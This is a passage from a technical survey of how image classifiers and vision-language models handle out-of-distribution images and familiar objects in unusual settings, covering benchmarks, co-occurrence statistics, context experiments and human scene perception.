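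The companion collection, ImageNet-A, contains 7,500 photographs of known objects that classifiers misname. For dragonflies, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues downloaded 81,413 photographs and deleted those that a ResNet-50 recognised, which left 8,925. They limited how often each type of confusion could appear and picked 80 of the remaining 1,452 by hand. A newly trained ResNet-50 named 2.17 percent of the finished collection correctly. Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90 percent on standard photographs of the same classes, and the researchers estimate that their graduate students got about 90 percent on ImageNet-A.

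Some errors came from the surroundings. Classifiers associated snow with shovels and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, and they labelled different frames of a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. ImageNet-A is closer to the dog example than ImageNet-O is, because its objects are familiar and their setting can mislead a classifier. But ImageNet-A only tests whether a network names the object correctly, not whether it detects that the setting is odd.

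### Known objects in the OOD test sets

Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random images from each of the common out-of-distribution test sets for ImageNet. They found something from an ImageNet class in 59.5 percent of the images from a set of places, 57.0 percent of those from a set of plant, animal and fungus species, and 20.2 percent of those from ImageNet-O. Some classes overlapped by definition, such as "hayfield" with ImageNet's "hay". In other cases the object was incidental, such as a zebra in an image of stripes.

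Tests penalise good recognisers when an image of an unknown object also contains a known one. One test photograph showed a flying fox, which is not on ImageNet's list of classes, in front of oranges, which are. A Vision Transformer recognised the oranges with high confidence, so the test counted the photograph as a missed anomaly. A ResNet-50 wrongly labelled it "squirrel monkey", but the test counted this as a success because the model's confidence was low. In the species set, more than 85 percent of the images that one strong detector appeared to miss contained known objects.

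Bitterwolf and colleagues then built NINCO, a collection of 5,879 images from 64 unknown classes, and inspected every image themselves. Many of the eleven detectors they tested on it could not consistently beat softmax confidence. Many, including some that did well on natural photographs, also did poorly on simple synthetic images like those a failing camera might produce.

Cleaning the test sets was right for measuring the detection of unknown objects. But it also removed any picture of a familiar object in a strange place, so the cleaner tests are even less informative about cases like the dog.

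### Changes of style and changes of content

A detector can also succeed because two collections differ in style. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024) tried to prevent this by taking their unknown classes from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet's 1,000 classes come. They removed ambiguous classes by hand, kept 31,807 images from 637 classes, and tested nine detectors on 13 networks.

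Softmax confidence, the oldest of the nine scores, had an average AUROC of 0.798, and the best newer score reached 0.807. On an earlier test set from a different source, the best newer score had led softmax confidence by 5.5 percentage points, so much of the apparent progress may have come from differences between collections.

The newer scores were also more sensitive to style than softmax confidence was. One comparison tested the detectors on sketches of known objects and photographs of unknown ones. A detector of new classes should rate the sketches as more normal, but the nearest-neighbour score rated the sketch as more unusual in about 74 percent of sketch-photograph pairs (AUROC 0.263). Softmax confidence, with an AUROC of 0.464, was only slightly worse than chance.

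Even zooming in on a photograph can greatly change how normal a detector rates it. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky tried several scores on one ImageNet picture of an ostrich, and every score rated it more normal than over 99 percent of the unknown-class images. After a zoom, the network still classified it as an ostrich with 98 percent confidence. Softmax confidence rated the zoomed picture more normal than 95.3 percent of those images, compared with 83.7 percent for the energy score and 61.4 percent for a newer score called ReAct.

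Researchers applied detectors to networks with random parameters. Such a network has learned nothing about what is normal, so a detector should perform at chance. Instead, the detectors flagged blurred photographs as unusual and rated noisy ones as more normal than clean ones.

To show that a detector flags the dog in the gym because of the dog's actions rather than the lighting, a test would need matched photographs from the same gym, for instance with the dog standing beside the bench and a person lifting the bar. The OOD test sets described so far contain no such pairs.

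### Scores in 2025 and 2026

OpenOOD tests detectors under common conditions and publishes a leaderboard. According to its *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), the project covers 40 methods on six benchmarks. Four use the standard setting, and the other two, called "full-spectrum", include both semantic and covariate shift. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) added results for nearly 40 methods on ImageNet. All six benchmarks start from a classifier's list of labels, so a high place on the leaderboard doesn't mean a method can detect odd scenes.

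Recent work still uses this suite, and the results depend heavily on how much the unknown classes differ from the normal data. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) presents a detector based on a vision-language model. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the detector's AUROC was 1.000 on handwritten digits but 0.918 on CIFAR-100, whose photographs are more similar to those in CIFAR-10. With ImageNet as the normal data, its AUROC was 0.967 on textures and 0.842 on NINCO.

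*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison, covering eight classifiers combined with 21 detectors, as well as eight vision-language models. The table gives results for EVA02-L, the most accurate of the eight classifiers, next to the contamination that Bitterwolf and colleagues found. The miss rate is the share of OOD images that pass as normal (FPR95 in its second sense).

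| OOD test set | Images with known objects | Miss rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0.998 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5.8% | 0.988 |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 18.0% | 0.958 |
| Textures | 25.6% | 21.2% | 0.941 |
| Places | 59.5% | 25.3% | 0.946 |
| Species | 57.0% | 40.2% | 0.884 |
| NINCO | removed by hand | 16.9% | 0.967 |
| ImageNet-OOD | removed by hand | 18.8% | 0.962 |
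| Fi-ImageNet-1k | removed by hand | 65.0% | 0.842 |

These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Rozumnyi and colleagues report the best of the 21 detectors for each test set, and a user would have to choose one in advance. Still, ImageNet-O is now fairly easy, though it was close to impossible for the networks of 2019. In some of the remaining misses, the network has probably recognized a known object correctly.

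Fi-ImageNet-1k is much harder because its images come from ImageNet itself. They are validation photographs that the original annotators put in the wrong class, such as a Denison barb, a small striped fish, labeled "electric ray". The set has 655 images, and about 55 percent show a close relative of the labeled class. Every combination of classifier and detector had a miss rate of at least 64 percent. Because these images had already fooled people, the result applies to the hardest unknown objects rather than typical ones.

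Vision-language models did worse when their detectors used only the 1,000 known labels, with a miss rate of 71.8 percent at best. They improved when Rozumnyi and colleagues added "negative" labels for things outside the list. An existing method called NegLabel compares the image with both sets of labels and computes

s(x) = K / (K + N)

where K is the total for the known labels and N the total for the negative ones. Each label contributes exp(c / 0.01), where c is the cosine similarity between the label's embedding and the image's. The detector flags images with a low s(x).

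Suppose the picture of the bench-pressing dog has a similarity of 0.30 with "Labrador", and the closest negative label is "treadmill" at 0.25. If we ignore all other labels, s(x) is e³⁰ / (e³⁰ + e²⁵), or 0.99, and the detector classifies the picture as normal. Adding the negative label "dog lifting a barbell", with a similarity of 0.33, lowers s(x) to 0.05.

The average miss rate of the eight models depended heavily on the choice of negative labels. It was 74.6 percent with labels from WordNet, a large database of English words, and 58.6 percent with about 19,600 labels that a language model had suggested as close relatives of the known classes. It fell to 13.8 percent when Rozumnyi and colleagues supplied the correct names of the test objects. They conclude that the embeddings contain enough information and that the vocabulary is the bottleneck.

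The vocabulary would be a bigger problem for odd scenes, because a thousand labels form 499,500 pairs, and the objects in each pair can be related in several ways.

Vision-language models also make it less clear what counts as unknown, because they can recognise many things that aren't on any fixed list. Luo, Yang and colleagues therefore tested each concept separately in *What Remains OOD?* (2026). They gave 37 models images of 560 concepts, including recent products (classed as "time-lagged"), fictional things and unusual viewpoints. They counted a concept as recognised if the similarity between the image and the concept's name was higher than a threshold set on 2,000 reference images.

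Recognition ranged from 1.3 to 79.8 percent on the full set and from 0.5 to 59.6 percent on a harder subset. Newer models were not always better. Models released in 2022 averaged 48.4 percent on the harder subset, compared with 41.1 percent for those from 2023 and 52.4 percent for those from 2025. The subset may exaggerate the difficulty because Luo and colleagues formed it from images that an early CLIP model matched poorly to their assigned concept, and some of these may be web search results that don't show the concept.

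Models that answer questions about images also have trouble with unusual-looking ones. On *OODBench* (2026), which tests familiar categories under covariate shift, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93 percent on ordinary images to 58 and 42 percent on two OOD sets. When prompted to reason step by step, it scored 52 and 45 percent on those sets. GPT-4o is well behind the best models of late 2026, so these numbers may be out of date. They also measure whether a model answers correctly about an object, and a wrong answer doesn't show whether the model could tell that the image was unusual.

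Most researchers still use the same kinds of test images when they add a language model to the detector. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) uses a multimodal model to suggest candidate unknown labels, but its test images are again textures, places, plants and unknown classes from ImageNet.

### A check on apple leaves

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) tested detectors on a practical task outside the usual collections. A ResNet-18 learned to sort photographs of apple leaves into four diseases and "healthy", with a balanced accuracy of 93.4 percent. Shah then tested whether detectors could tell the leaves from cars, textures and flowers.

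| Method | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 |
| Energy score, no retraining | 0.516 | 0.777 | 0.404 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.873 | 0.933 | 0.826 |
| Energy score, with fine-tuning | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 |

The values are AUROCs. Softmax confidence did not separate cars from apple leaves, which suggests that the good results on ImageNet don't carry over to a small, specialised classifier. Replacing softmax confidence with the energy score hardly helped. Fine-tuning the network to give outliers a higher energy worked much better, but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

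The fine-tuning used 1,600 images from ImageNet-O as examples of outliers. These are everyday photographs, so the network may have learned only to separate close-ups of leaves from everything else. A closer equivalent of the bench-pressing dog would be a leaf with two diseases that don't normally occur together. Shah removed all leaves with more than one disease label, because overlapping classes make it hard to define what counts as out-of-distribution, and left them for future work.

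### Familiar objects in unfamiliar combinations

A few studies test combinations of known objects. For *Expecting The Unexpected* (2023), Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues collected 2,000 photographs in which at least two of 17 ImageNet classes took up a large part of the image. They used ImageNet photographs of the same 17 classes as the normal images.

On a Vision Transformer, the best single score had an AUROC of 0.725, and softmax confidence had 0.719. A version of the Mahalanobis score that averages over all layers had an AUROC of 0.261, so it usually rated the combinations of objects as more normal than the ordinary photographs. On similar photographs with only one of the classes, all detectors were near chance, which shows that they were mainly responding to the second object.

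The energy score reached 0.713, although in the earlier logit example it gave a dog with a barbell a more normal score than a dog alone. Real networks probably give each object a lower logit when the picture contains another object, so softmax and energy may both flag the dog with the barbell. But Guille-Escuret and colleagues chose their photographs because they had two large objects, not because they were strange, so the same scores would also flag many ordinary pairs.

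The most direct test used simulated driving scenes. In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) placed familiar things where they would mislead a self-driving car, such as a stop sign pictured on a billboard or a traffic light carried by a truck. They also put an aeroplane, boat, elephant, robot or train in the next lane. They compared two standard detectors with a monitor in which a language model read a list of the objects in view and looked for possible problems. One standard detector, SCOD, estimates how uncertain the object recogniser is. The other measures a scene's Mahalanobis distance from normal driving scenes.

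| | Cases | SCOD | Mahalanobis | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign on a billboard | 16 | 2 | 5 | 15 |
| Traffic light on a truck | 19 | 12 | 9 | 16 |
| Strange object in the next lane | 15 | 1 | 10 | 15 |
| All anomalies | 50 | 15 | 24 | 46 |
| False alarms on normal observations | 1,585 | 7% | 21% | 22% |

The standard detectors' results, though modest, may still overstate how well they notice unusual scenes. The recogniser often failed to detect the truck, so SCOD may have been responding to that error instead of to the misplaced traffic light. The strange objects looked like cartoons, which would increase their Mahalanobis distance wherever they were. The scoring was also generous, because a single alarm while the anomaly was in view counted as a detection. In the drives that included an anomaly, the Mahalanobis detector raised false alarms on 37 percent of the normal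 observations. At that rate, two independent observations would produce at least one alarm by chance 60 percent of the time.

The language model's lead is large, but its threshold was not matched to that of SCOD, which raised far fewer false alarms. The language model was also poor at catching the object recogniser's mistakes, which is what SCOD was designed to do. Elhafsi and colleagues found that SCOD caught 80 percent of these mistakes and the language model 9 percent, with similar false-alarm rates. A recogniser that correctly identifies a stop sign on a billboard has made no mistake, so SCOD is unlikely to raise an alarm.

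No published study appears to have tested the standard detectors for ImageNet classifiers on photographs of familiar objects in strange combinations. Suitable photographs have been scarce. Mishra and colleagues note that one existing collection of out-of-context pictures has only 42 test images, and they assembled a new one with 479 anomalous and 547 normal photographs. They use it to compare detectors trained on synthetic examples of both normal and anomalous combinations, whereas a standard detector would have to recognise the dog on the weight bench as unusual after seeing only normal pictures.

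## Experiments that put objects in the wrong setting

Standard test sets contain few images of familiar objects in strange places, so some researchers make their own. They paste, render or photograph an ordinary object where it doesn't belong, and usually measure whether a network still names it correctly.

Experiments that put objects in the wrong setting could show that a system recognizes objects less accurately there, that its internal activity encodes the mismatch, or that it reports the mismatch. None of these findings implies the others. For example, a network that mistakes a dog for a person because there is a barbell in the image may not encode any mismatch. Nearly all the evidence so far is about recognition.

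### Early demonstrations

The best-known early test used an object detector, a network that draws a box around each object it finds and labels it, unlike the detectors in the previous sections, which scored whole images for unusualness. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut an elephant out of one photograph and pasted it at various positions into a photograph of a living room. At many positions the detector missed the elephant, and at one it labelled the elephant a chair. Adding the elephant also changed the results for other objects. In some versions the detector no longer found a cup or a book, and in one it relabelled a chair as a couch.

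Researchers moved pasted objects across 29 photographs in small steps and compared the detections of the other objects with those in the original picture. By a fairly loose standard, these detections changed at 20.6 percent of positions. The figure was 4.5 percent when the pasted object covered none of the others, so most of the changes came from objects hiding each other.

The elephant's strangeness is only one possible cause of the other errors. Pasting creates sharp edges that natural photographs don't have. The detector also made errors when Rosenfeld and colleagues copied an object to another place in its own picture, where it was hardly out of context. In another example, a detector labelled a partly visible cat as a zebra. Blanking out everything outside the cat's box didn't change the label, but also blanking out everything except the cat inside the box changed it to "cat". Adding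 random noise outside the box then changed it to "dog". Surrounding pixels can therefore affect a label even when they show nothing meaningful.

Real photographs avoid the problem of pasted edges. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Sara Beery, Grant Van Horn and Pietro Perona, 2018) found that networks missed animals at unfamiliar locations. The same year, the writer Janelle Shane described how an image-labelling system misnamed sheep that were indoors or in trees. But a new location may also change the light and the camera angle, which can cause errors even when nothing in the scene is unusual. *When Pigs Fly* (Philipp Bomatter and colleagues, 2021) used controlled scenes, where an experimenter can change the surroundings and keep the object the same.

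### Measuring how well two objects go together

These experiments relied on the researchers' own sense of which settings were wrong. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, use a statistic instead. Normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI) compares how often two kinds of object appear in the same photograph with how often they would do so by chance:

NPMI(a, b) = log[p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))] / (−log p(a, b))

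Here p(a) is the share of photographs that contain object a, and p(a, b) is the share that contain both a and b. The score is 0 if the two objects appear together as often as chance predicts, positive if more often, and negative if less often. The denominator keeps the score between −1 (never together) and 1 (always together), which makes scores for common and rare objects comparable.

Gairola and colleagues used the 117,266 annotated training images in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, to calculate the score for every pair of its 80 object categories. A toaster scores high with a microwave and low with a car, and it never appears with a giraffe.

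COCO has no category for barbells, but invented numbers can show how the measure would treat the bench-pressing dog. Suppose that a million photographs include 40,000 with a dog, 2,000 with a barbell and 60 with both. By chance, we would expect 1,000,000 × 0.04 × 0.002 = 80 photographs with both. The score is therefore

NPMI = log(60/80) / (−log 0.00006) = −0.288 / 9.72 ≈ −0.03

By this measure, dogs and barbells are an unremarkable pair. If only one photograph in the million showed both, the score would be −0.32.

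The measure also doesn't distinguish a dog beside a barbell from a dog lifting one, because it only counts whether both are present. The score would be −0.03 whether the 60 photographs all showed dogs asleep next to weights or all showed dogs lifting them. Gairola and colleagues acknowledge that NPMI captures co-occurrence rather than plausibility. They also asked five people to rate how often two named objects occur in the same real-world scene, and the ratings agreed well with the scores (a rank correlation of 0.81). But the raters saw only the two names, so they couldn't take the arrangement into account either.

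### Recognition in typical and atypical company

Gairola and colleagues use these scores to measure typicality bias, the tendency to recognise an object less well when its usual companions are absent. For each category, they classed the 20% of its partners with the highest scores as typical and the 20% with the lowest as atypical. For dogs, a frisbee is typical and a spoon is atypical. They then compared how well a model recognised the category in photographs with only typical partners and in photographs with only atypical ones. Because the cut-offs are relative, a partner with a score of −0.03 could still count as atypical if most others scored higher.

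All the model families tested did worse with atypical partners, by 5.4 to 11.0 percentage points. A version of the object detector Co-DINO with a large image network had the smallest gap. The table gives the gaps for five other models on COCO photographs and on synthetic scenes.

| Model | What it does | Gap on photographs | Gap on synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-DINO (ResNet-50) | draws boxes, fixed labels | 9.5 | 6.3 |
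| Grounding DINO | draws boxes, labels given as text | 6.3 | 2.4 |
| DINOv3 with a linear classifier | labels the whole image | 8.6 | 23.9 |
| CLIP | matches the image to label texts | 9.5 | 10.8 |
| OpenCLIP | matches the image to label texts | 11.0 | 14.7 |

The accuracy measures differ between families, so small differences between rows mean little. Photographs with atypical partners may also be harder for other reasons, such as clutter, which weakens them as evidence. When Gairola and colleagues sorted the photographs using co-occurrence scores from a different collection, the gaps shrank by 0.5 to 3.9 points in the models they checked, though none disappeared.

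The synthetic scenes allow more control and include pairs of objects that never appear together in COCO's training photographs. To make each scene, a program chose an object and up to five partners, either all typical or all atypical. In most cases a language model then planned their positions and wrote a caption, which an image generator used to render the picture. Other networks checked that each picture contained every intended object and no unwanted ones, and fewer than half of the rendered scenes passed. The final benchmark has 5,523 scenes. Typical and atypical scenes with the same number of partners have objects of nearly the same size.

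Atypical accompanying objects impair recognition more when there are more of them. Gairola and colleagues trained a version of DINOv3 to label COCO objects and measured its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It scored about 92 on single objects in both natural and unusual settings. With four typical accompanying objects it scored 88.6, but with four atypical ones it scored 48.0. The object detectors' scores fell much less, perhaps because they classify each region separately, while a whole-image classifier does not.

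They also tested whether the arrangement of objects mattered. In COCO photographs, some pairs of objects have a usual layout, such as a rider above a horse. The synthetic scenes ignore these layouts, so a network that relied on them should have more trouble with those pairs. They found no measurable effect, but they had only 86 pairs to compare. The direction from one object to another is also a crude measure of arrangement, since a dog lying under a racked barbell and a dog pressing one could have the same layout.

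### Larger models and more data

Model size had a mixed effect. On the synthetic scenes, larger models trained on the same data had smaller gaps. OpenCLIP's gap fell from 16.5 points in the smallest version tested to 11.0 in the largest, and DINOv3's fell from 28.1 to 19.8.

Models trained on more data had larger gaps. CLIP, trained on 400 million image-text pairs, had a gap of 10.8 points, while an OpenCLIP model of similar size, trained on about 2 billion pairs, had a gap of 14.7. Three generations of DINO models, trained on increasingly large collections, had gaps of 19.3, 21.5 and 23.9 points, but their training methods also changed, so the data may not be the cause. A larger web collection contains more strange pictures, but it also contains more ordinary ones, and it may not change how often objects appear together.

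### A comparison with people

Image generators make mistakes, and a badly drawn object would be hard for anyone to recognise. To test this explanation, Gairola and colleagues showed people 100 scenes with a single object in a natural setting and 100 with objects that rarely or never appear together in COCO. The participants listed everything they could identify, without knowing which object mattered.

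The participants named the main object in 98.3 percent of the single-object scenes and 97.3 percent of the strange ones. The trained DINOv3 classifier recognised it in 98 percent of the single-object scenes but 67 percent of the strange ones. Both results are for the same scenes, which came from an earlier version of the benchmark with looser quality checks.

The extra objects in the strange scenes probably explain little of the classifier's drop from its score on single-object scenes, because adding one or two objects that typically appear with the first lowered its F1 by only about 2 points. The pictures contained enough information to identify the object, but the classifier failed to use it.

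### Training on strange combinations

If networks rely on familiar company because their training photographs are full of it, different training pictures should help. A common technique is to paste cut-out objects at random into training photographs. Gairola and colleagues modified this so that unusual partners appear more often. Their rule takes the category a of the largest object in a photograph and chooses a category j to paste with probability

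P(j | a) ∝ exp(3.5 × (1 − NPMI(a, j)) / 2)

The method sets the fraction to 1 for categories that never appear with a. In the invented collection, a barbell would have a weight of exp(3.5 × 0.515), or about 6, for a photograph of a dog. A category that never appears with dogs would have a weight of exp(3.5), or about 33, so the program would paste it between five and six times as often as a barbell. The full method also trains the network further on some synthetic scenes of unusual combinations, then averages the resulting network with the one it started from.

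For the DINOv3 classifier, the method removed the gap on the synthetic scenes and reduced the gap on COCO photographs from 5.5 to 3.9 points. Ordinary pasting did nearly as well:

| Training of DINOv3 | Gap on photographs | Gap on synthetic scenes | Score on never-together scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.5 | 22.2 | 62.6 |
| Random pasting | 4.1 | −0.7 | 95.0 |
| Pasting that favours unusual partners | 3.9 | −0.8 | 96.1 |

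Most of the benefit therefore comes from varying what an object appears with, and favoring unusual pairings adds little. The object detector Co-DINO improved less on photographs, where the best version of the method reduced its gap from 9.2 to 8.5 points.

The improvement also didn't carry over well to photographs from a second collection, Objects365, where the DINOv3 gap was 7.9 points after standard training and 7.7 after the full method. The near-perfect synthetic results may partly reflect the classifier's training on pasted and generated pictures. But Gairola and colleagues found that the benefit extended to categories that didn't appear in the generated training scenes.

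Removing companion objects from the training photographs was less effective. In a separate experiment, the researchers took photographs with exactly two object categories, erased one, and filled in the hole. The gap on synthetic images fell only from 20.0 to 18.2 points, and the gap on photographs grew slightly. Erasing objects can produce training photographs of dogs alone, but it doesn't add unusual pairings such as a dog with a barbell.

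This kind of training helps the network recognise a dog in a gym, but doesn't teach it that a dog in a gym is unusual. It could even lead the network to ignore the setting.

### Unexpected and missing objects

Multimodal models can also make mistakes by relying on what a setting usually contains. *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-5 was shown an image of an office with a prominent train in it. It correctly reported a computer mouse but answered that there was no train. Shown a baseball field, it reported a ball that wasn't there.

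They explain both errors as a conflict between evidence from the image region where the object is or would be and evidence from the rest of the scene. If the region is unclear, the scene decides the answer. To use invented figures, suppose that one office in a thousand contains a train, and that the pixels favour a train by 200 to 1. The combined odds are still about 5 to 1 against a train, so "no" is the better guess. If the pixels favoured a train by 10,000 to 1, the combined odds would be about 10 to 1 for it. A wrong "no" can therefore be a sensible guess, but it hides the interesting fact that the two sources of evidence disagree.

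In a small first test, Li, Ling and colleagues asked four models 50 questions about whether a picture contained a certain object. The models answered almost all of them correctly, with F1 scores between 96 and 100. The researchers then kept the pictures but asked about different objects. For a picture of a baseball field, they replaced a question about a baseball bat with one about a vehicle. For a picture of a cow in the countryside, they replaced a question about a truck with one about a sheep, which wasn't there. The scores fell to between 58 and 61, close to the roughly 50 expected from guessing.

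Visual difficulty could still explain the drop, although they argue that it can't because the pictures were the same. A vehicle behind a baseball field may be much smaller or blurrier than the bat. Their larger benchmark provides better evidence because they compared objects of similar size. GPT-5 found 94 percent of large objects on an older benchmark that doesn't select for odd settings, and 84 percent on theirs. For medium-sized objects, the figures were 88 and 72 percent.

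The larger benchmark has 2,000 questions about COCO photographs, half of them about objects that are present. Li, Ling and colleagues found unexpected objects by giving GPT-5 a list of the larger objects in a picture and asking whether each smaller one was likely to be there too. They kept those for which the answer was no. They found absent objects that seemed plausible by using CLIP to pick the ones that best matched a similar picture.

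They tested 18 multimodal models and two object detectors. The table shows how often four of these systems made each kind of mistake.

| System | Missed an unexpected object | Reported an absent object | Overall F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 25% | 15% | 79.6 |
| GPT-5 | 29% | 11% | 78.6 |
| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro | 8% | 45% | 72.5 |
| OWLv2 | 37% | 19% | 72.0 |

Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro, an object detector, missed few unexpected objects but also reported nearly half of the absent objects as present. A low miss rate may therefore only mean that a system readily reports objects as present. GPT-5 may also have been at a disadvantage, because the researchers used GPT-5's own expectations to choose the unexpected objects. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

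Training on similar questions helped, mostly by reducing how often a model reported objects that seemed likely but were absent. Li, Ling and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on 600 questions by reinforcement learning. The model generated eight answers to each question, received separate rewards for correctness and format, and learned to favour answers that scored better than the rest. Its F1 rose from 79.6 to 82.8. It correctly rejected 89.8 percent of absent objects, up from 84.7 percent, but the share of unexpected objects it found rose only from 74.6 to 75.9 percent.

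### Naming a misplaced object

In *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) pointed models to a region of a picture and asked what was in it, so the question didn't name the object in advance as a yes-or-no question does. They used an image generator to replace one object in each of 2,241 photographs. For instance, a large piece of ham might replace the laptop on an office desk. The replacements had low, medium or high relatedness to the type of scene, measured by the similarity between word embeddings of the object and the scene.

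Six models correctly named about 80 percent of the original objects, and did equally well when the replacement was another object of the same kind. When the replacement was a different kind of object, they correctly named about 50 percent of those with high relatedness to the scene and about 40 percent of those with medium or low relatedness. The largest drop therefore came from changing the kind of object, even when the new one suited the scene. Some of these replacements may have been harder to recognise, or to name as the researchers expected. Only the further drop of about 10 points is clearly related to how well the object fitted the scene, and four of the six models did no worse with low relatedness than with medium.

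A second manipulation gives clearer evidence that the surroundings interfere with recognition. Merlo and colleagues covered either the object or the rest of the picture with visual noise. For objects with low relatedness, the models did better the more noise covered the surroundings. For most other objects, they did best with moderate noise and somewhat worse with more, so some of the context was useful. When moderate noise covered the object, the models could often guess an original object, such as a laptop on a desk, from its surroundings, but not a replacement, such as a ham. Accuracy fell to about 50 percent for the original objects and nearly to zero for the replacements.

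### Evidence from internal activations

Merlo and colleagues also examined the attention weights of one of the six models, LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B. These weights determine how much each part of the image contributes when the model generates a word. The researchers divided the attention on the object's region by the attention on the rest of the image.

The ratio was higher for objects with low relatedness to their setting than for those with high relatedness, mainly in the middle layers. This was also true when the model named the object incorrectly, which suggests that it may detect the mismatch even when it fails to recognise the object. The network would then be encoding information that doesn't appear in its output.

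The researchers found the same pattern in VISIONS, a set of 1,136 real photographs of indoor scenes in which someone had physically placed fitting or unfitting objects. Traces left by an image generator can't explain that result, but they might have drawn attention to the replaced objects in the edited images, where the model attended slightly more to a generated laptop than to the original one.

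Inferring a mismatch from high attention is less secure. An object that looks unfamiliar or is hard to name might attract more attention in any setting. Among correctly named objects, attention was lowest for those that fitted moderately well and rose again for those that fitted best, so a high ratio could mean that an object fits either very badly or very well. Merlo and colleagues note that people's eye movements show a similar pattern.

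To detect a mismatch, a model needs some expectation of where an object belongs. *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models* (Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, 2026) tested whether two models, LLaVA 1.5 and InternVL3.5, have such expectations by replacing everything in an image except one object with grey. It used 2,392 objects from eight types of scene, such as kitchens, bedrooms and coasts.

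Given only the object, LLaVA chose the correct scene out of eight in 58.6 percent of cases and InternVL in 53.4 percent, compared with 12.5 percent by chance. Many of the wrong answers were reasonable, because the same object can belong in several rooms. When Vilas and colleagues accepted any scene in which the object appeared in their data, both models scored about 85 percent. Objects that are common in one type of scene and rare in others were the most informative. For example, a barbell would presumably suggest a gym more strongly than a dog would suggest any one place.

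The models could sometimes infer the scene without recognising the object. When LLaVA misidentified the object, it still chose the correct scene in 41.8 percent of cases, and InternVL did so in 31.0 percent. Restoring the object's surroundings raised InternVL's accuracy at identifying the object from 76 to 91 percent but lowered LLaVA's from 71 to 62 percent, even though the scenes were ordinary.

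Vilas and colleagues then looked for scene information in the models' activations. At each layer, they converted the embeddings of the image patches into scores for words and checked the score for the correct scene's name. Even in the first layer, this score helped predict whether the model would choose the correct scene, with an AUROC of 0.67 for LLaVA and 0.63 for InternVL. In later layers, the AUROC rose to about 0.8 for both.

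They also compared each object's activations with and without its surroundings. When the activations changed less, answers about both the scene and the object were more likely to be correct. For the dog in the gym, a stable representation would still indicate a dog, and the bench and barbell could separately indicate a gym.

This means that a model can represent both an object that suggests one place and surroundings that suggest another. The experiment doesn't show that the model compares them, because it included no odd scenes. Researchers could test this directly by training a simple classifier on the model's activations to tell fitting objects from misplaced ones, then checking it on new objects and scenes. Success would show that the activations contain information about whether an object fits its scene, though not that the model uses that information in its answers.

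These experiments also gave the models no real chance to report anything odd. Li, Ling and colleagues asked for a yes or no answer, and Vilas and colleagues offered a list of options. Merlo and colleagues told the models to answer with "the object's name only". A model that correctly answered "ham" might or might not have been able to say that a ham is out of place on an office desk.

### Combining the object with its surroundings

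Surroundings often help identify an object, so a recogniser that ignores them loses information. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, cite an ImageNet experiment in which a classifier trained only on backgrounds correctly labelled nearly 75 percent of the images that a classifier trained only on objects got wrong. In their own examples, the background helps identify a bear whose facial markings are partly hidden, but it misleads in the case of a cheetah in South African snow, which might pass for a snow leopard.

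The RCOR method makes one prediction from the whole image and others from cropped regions. A separate network proposes the regions and gives each a score w for how much it looks like a complete object. The classifier labels each region with a confidence p, and RCOR keeps the region with the highest product of w and p. It compares this product with the classifier's confidence in its label for the whole image, multiplied by the highest w of any region, and chooses the label with the larger value.

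Suppose the box around the bench-pressing dog has the highest w, at 0.8. The classifier labels this region "Labrador" with 90 percent confidence and the whole picture "barbell" with 60 percent. The products are 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so the system outputs "Labrador". Janouskova and colleagues report that this rule is usually about as accurate as the better of the two predictions, and often more accurate, on both ordinary images and images with misleading backgrounds.

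The rule makes the dog easier to name but discards the disagreement between the two labels. A developer could instead raise an alarm whenever the region and the whole picture get different labels. However, the labels can differ for reasons unrelated to whether the scene is unusual, and the alarm would go off for two such examples from Janouskova and colleagues. In one, CLIP mislabels an apple as a tennis ball because of its surroundings. In the other, CLIP correctly labels the whole picture "car" but labels the cropped car "plug", because the crop leaves out the context it needed.

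## Experiments on people looking at odd scenes

People are the natural standard for judging whether a machine notices something odd, but their performance varies widely. They can spot a misplaced object in a drawing shown for 150 milliseconds, but they can also overlook a person in a gorilla suit.

### Five relations between an object and its scene

Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982) proposed in *Scene Perception* that five relations distinguish a coherent scene from a display of unrelated objects. They illustrated each relation with a fire hydrant that violates it. The last column applies the relations to the bench-pressing dog.

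| Relation | Usual rule | Hydrant that breaks it | Bench-pressing dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Objects rest on something | Floats in the air | Follows the rule |
| Interposition | Objects hide what is behind them | A building shows through it | Follows the rule |
| Probability | Objects appear in certain kinds of scene | Stands in a kitchen | Breaks it, since dogs are rare in gyms |
| Position | Objects have usual places within a scene | Stands on top of a mailbox | Arguably breaks it, since a dog would normally be on the floor |
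| Size | Objects have familiar relative sizes | Is larger than a building | Follows the rule |

Biederman and colleagues did not rate an object's position if they had already judged the object improbable in the scene. Under that rule, the dog breaks only Probability. They later suspected they should have rated position as well, because even an improbable object is more likely in some positions than in others.

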